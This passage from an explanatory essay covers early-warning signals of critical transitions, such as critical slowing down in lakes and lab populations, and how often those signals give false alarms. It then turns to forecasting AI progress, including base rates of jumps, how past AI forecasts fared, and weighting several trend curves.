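A system may also show signs of instability before it reaches a threshold. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes one sign, critical slowing down, that should appear in many kinds of system. A stable system recovers after a small disturbance, as a lake does after a storm. Near some thresholds, the forces that pull the system back weaken, so it recovers more slowly, and at the threshold it no longer recovers.

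Ecologists can rarely disturb a whole lake just to time its recovery. But small disturbances happen constantly, and slow recovery changes the pattern of fluctuations. Let y be a system's distance from its usual state, measured once a month:

y(next month) = a·y(this month) + σε

Here a is the share of a disturbance left after a month, ε is a random shock and σ sets the size of the shocks. The share a is also the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each month resembles the one before. The variance, or average squared distance from the usual state, is σ²/(1 − a²). Autocorrelation and variance both rise as recovery slows.

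| Autocorrelation (a) | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 1.3σ² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 5.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 months | 50σ² |

A nuclear pile below its threshold behaves the same way, with *k* in place of *a* and generations of neutrons in place of months. The method is attractive because a forecaster can use it without knowing the mechanism, which Fermi's group did know.

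However, the warning can come late. In the lake equation used earlier, the clear state disappears when the inflow of nutrients reaches 0.66. As the inflow rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the lake's recovery rate falls by only 27%. At an inflow of 0.65 it has fallen by 65%, but by then the lake is almost at the threshold. Scheffer and colleagues are more optimistic. They say the slowing starts far from the threshold in various models, and they also expect a weaker signal before thresholds that don't lead to a sudden collapse.

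### How well the warnings work

The best field evidence comes from an experiment, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, in which ecologists tried to push a lake over a threshold. They gradually added top predators over three years and monitored an untouched neighboring lake. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. In one analysis of past climates that Scheffer and colleagues cite, autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt shifts. But researchers chose those eight cases because a shift had happened, so the analysis doesn't show how often autocorrelation rises without a shift following.

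Laboratory populations give a better idea of how common false alarms are. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* tested combinations of signals on populations of a single-celled predator. A sensitive alarm gave warnings up to 16 days before the threshold, but more than half of them were false positives. A stricter alarm cut the false-positive rate to about 10% and still detected up to 65% of real cases.

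Even the stricter alarm would often mislead if collapses were rare. Suppose 5% of monitored populations are about to collapse. Out of 1,000 populations, the alarm goes off for about 33 of the 50 in danger and for 95 of the 950 that are safe, so only about one alarm in four is real.

The signals did worse in a test on ordinary monitoring data. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of calculating the warnings on plankton data from nine lakes. They chose the data preparation that worked best on the lakes that did cross a threshold, which should have made the results look better. The best approach combined several plankton series and was right 71% of the time on yearly data, but the uncertainty range included pure chance. One standard method was right only 29% of the time.

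They also tested a machine-learning model trained to spot thresholds. In one version it recognised 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a threshold, but only 20% of those that weren't. When they rescaled the data, the figures changed to 12% and 77%. So the model mostly gave the same answer whether or not a lake was heading for a threshold, and that answer depended on how the data were scaled.

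Breaks are hard to forecast partly because many abrupt changes don't involve a gradual approach to a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues looked at plant and animal plankton separately in each lake, and only four of the 18 cases met their criteria for a true threshold. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* lists other causes of sudden change, such as a large random shock, or conditions that change faster than the system can adjust. These may give no warning. In some systems recovery even speeds up before the change, so variance and autocorrelation fall.

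The absence of a signal can also be hard to interpret. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning in either bird population it examined, but nobody knew whether either was about to crash. A manager can't tell from such a result whether the birds are safe or the method has failed.

### Looking for the same signals in AI

Technology trends are a poor fit for this method because it needs a system that normally returns to a usual state. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technological progress, shocks to a product's cost never fade, so the autocorrelation of its deviations is always 1. A test for critical slowing down could therefore give a false alarm for an ordinary product that was getting cheaper. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) warn of this kind of mistake in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*. They identify classes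 of systems that always show the signals but never undergo an abrupt transition.

The growth equation for AI research gives another reason for doubt. Suppose human effort grows at a steady rate n, and a lucky discovery puts capability slightly ahead of its expected path. Below the threshold at which feedback from AI can sustain itself, that lead fades at a rate of λn, however strong the feedback is. With λ at 0.6 and human effort doubling every 18 months, half of the lead disappears in 2.5 years. In this simple model, recovery doesn't slow down near the threshold. The warning would come from the pace of progress, which rises as feedback gets stronger.

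Forecasting is more promising for single training runs. In 2023 Pascal Notsawo and colleagues studied grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy seen in small networks, and found that certain oscillations in a network's loss early in training could predict whether it would grok much later. Their result is for small networks on simple tasks, and it uses a different signal from critical slowing down. It also doesn't predict when a new kind of model will change the pace of the whole field.

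For the field as a whole, the available tests mainly detect accelerations that have already begun. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long on average.

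The method's 38% false-alarm rate also makes an alarm weak evidence of a real acceleration. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just accelerated, and the test always detects a real acceleration. After an alarm, the chance rises to only about 23%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not a new forecast.

### The odds of a jump from past cases

Without a useful warning, a forecaster can use a base rate, the frequency of jumps in comparable cases. In AI Impacts' count of past jumps, a trend had on average a 0.1% chance per year of a jump worth at least a century of progress, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps.

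Suppose an AI measure will set 17 new records over the next 28 months. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large jump is about 0.2%. At 1.4% per record, it is

1 − 0.986^17 = 21%

Counting by records gives an answer about 90 times as large as counting by years. Both rates come from the same histories, but records in those histories were typically many years apart, while new records on this AI measure come about every seven weeks. Which rate to use depends on whether the chance of a jump accumulates with time or with the number of records set.

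A third base rate is Grace's figure of 14% for the share of progress that came in large jumps. It can help answer questions such as whether AI will pass a particular score gradually or all at once, but it can't help predict when AI will reach that score.

None of these figures is a usable forecast for AI. They are more like upper limits, because AI Impacts searched for trends with jumps. A jump worth a century of progress also makes little sense for a measure that doubles every few months, as METR's time horizon does.

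A more useful base rate would be how often AI records have been, say, six months ahead of trend. Forecasters would have to choose the measures first and include all the unremarkable records. They would also need to count related results carefully, since one new model can set records on dozens of benchmarks in a day.

### How AI forecasts have fared

In 2021 and 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave probabilities for one of their disagreements, whether an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold.

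Yudkowsky did better, but not by much, since he also thought this outcome was unlikely. If he really meant 16%, someone who had considered the two men equally credible beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's view about two-thirds of the weight. The result of one olympiad isn't enough evidence to settle whether AI will take off suddenly.

Larger groups were also too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament for AI specialists and for superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world affairs. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 and typically expected it in 2035. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance and typically expected it in 2030.

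The institute later checked the olympiad forecast together with forecasts for three AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and specialists had assigned 24.6%. The same advances in language models affected all four questions, so the failures aren't independent. But the errors were all in the same direction.

The forecasts were wrong for different reasons. In 2021 forecasters hired by Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, to rise from about 7% to 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. The series had hardly any history, and a fitted curve would have missed the jump too. The institute's tournament ran mostly after that result, yet its participants still expected much slower progress on MATH than followed. They seem to have wrongly assumed that the recent rise would fade.

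The olympiad forecasts are harder to classify. In 2021 forecasters had no good series of olympiad scores to extend, and the later change of pace with reasoning models certainly helped AI reach gold. But in July 2024, a year before that, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold that year, although they took up to three days on some problems. That result was a strong hint that gold was close, and anyone who still put the chance at 8% afterwards was ignoring it.

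*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, erred in the other direction by overestimating the pace of progress. It predicted that AI systems would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score in August was about 75%. The team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A later assessment raised that estimate to about 75%.

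In the scenario, an AI system can do all the coding work of a leading AI company by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months, until late 2027. In the scenario, progress keeps accelerating, so the error came from predicting too strong a break. The prediction was still much more accurate than a forecast of no change would have been.

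We can't grade most forecasts of general AI yet. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the typical predicted date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025. The main measures of AI progress did not slow that year, so a broken trend doesn't explain the later date. Forecasters may have decided that high benchmark scores meant less for real work than they had thought, and they may be right.

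Simple extrapolation did fairly well even when the trend changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deliberately tested the method from the worst possible date, the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. It extended the trend in its capability scores from that date, and the forecast was only slightly too low over the next year. A forecast several years ahead would have been much further off, because the gap between the old trend and the new one keeps growing.

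### Combining several curves

Forecasters can't tell in advance which curve will continue to fit, so it makes sense to use several. They can weight each one by how well it predicted results that weren't used to fit it, as in Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves.

To score each curve, the forecaster divides the possible results into bands and records the probability the curve gave to the band where the next result fell. The curve's score is the product of these probabilities over several results. The numbers below, for forecasts of METR's time horizon, are invented.

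| Curve | Probability given to each of five results | Score | Weight | Chance of month-long tasks by the chosen date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old doubling time | 30% | 0.0024 | 26% | 30% |
| Faster doubling since 2024 | 36% | 0.0060 | 65% | 90% |
| Levelling off | 24% | 0.0008 | 9% | 5% |

The weighted forecast is 67%. After only five results, small differences in accuracy have produced large differences in weight. That would be reasonable if the results were independent, but successive AI models share techniques and often errors. A simple correction is to take the square root of each score before calculating the weights, which then become 32%, 50% and 18%. This lowers the forecast to 56%.

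Each curve also needs an error range that widens the further ahead it forecasts, for the reasons Farmer and Lafond gave. With five years of data, their formula makes the typical error about two and a half times as large four years ahead as one year ahead. The curves can differ by more than that, so a combined forecast for the distant future may have two separate peaks, one for continued growth and one for a plateau. Its average could fall on a date that is unlikely under every curve, so the forecaster should report the whole range.

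Forecasters should decide before new results arrive what would make them drop each curve. Suitable rules for the time horizon might be:

| Curve | When to drop it |
|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | Three records in a row fall above its 80% range, or three in a row fall below it |
| Steadily shortening doubling time | Doublings stop getting shorter for two years |
| Levelling off | A record clearly passes the predicted ceiling |

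If the first curve were right and the errors were independent, three records in a row would fall outside its range on the same side only 0.2% of the time. Related errors make that more common, so it makes sense to check for a shared cause, such as a new set of tasks. The last rule would have ruled out the Pennsylvania team's single S-curve within months.

A forecaster can also usefully keep some weight, perhaps 10% or 20%, for a curve that nobody has drawn yet. In August 2024, for example, no weighting of the older curves would have predicted how quickly reasoning models improved. A forecaster who had kept some weight in reserve would still have missed the change, but could have started moving weight to a faster curve after the first few results.
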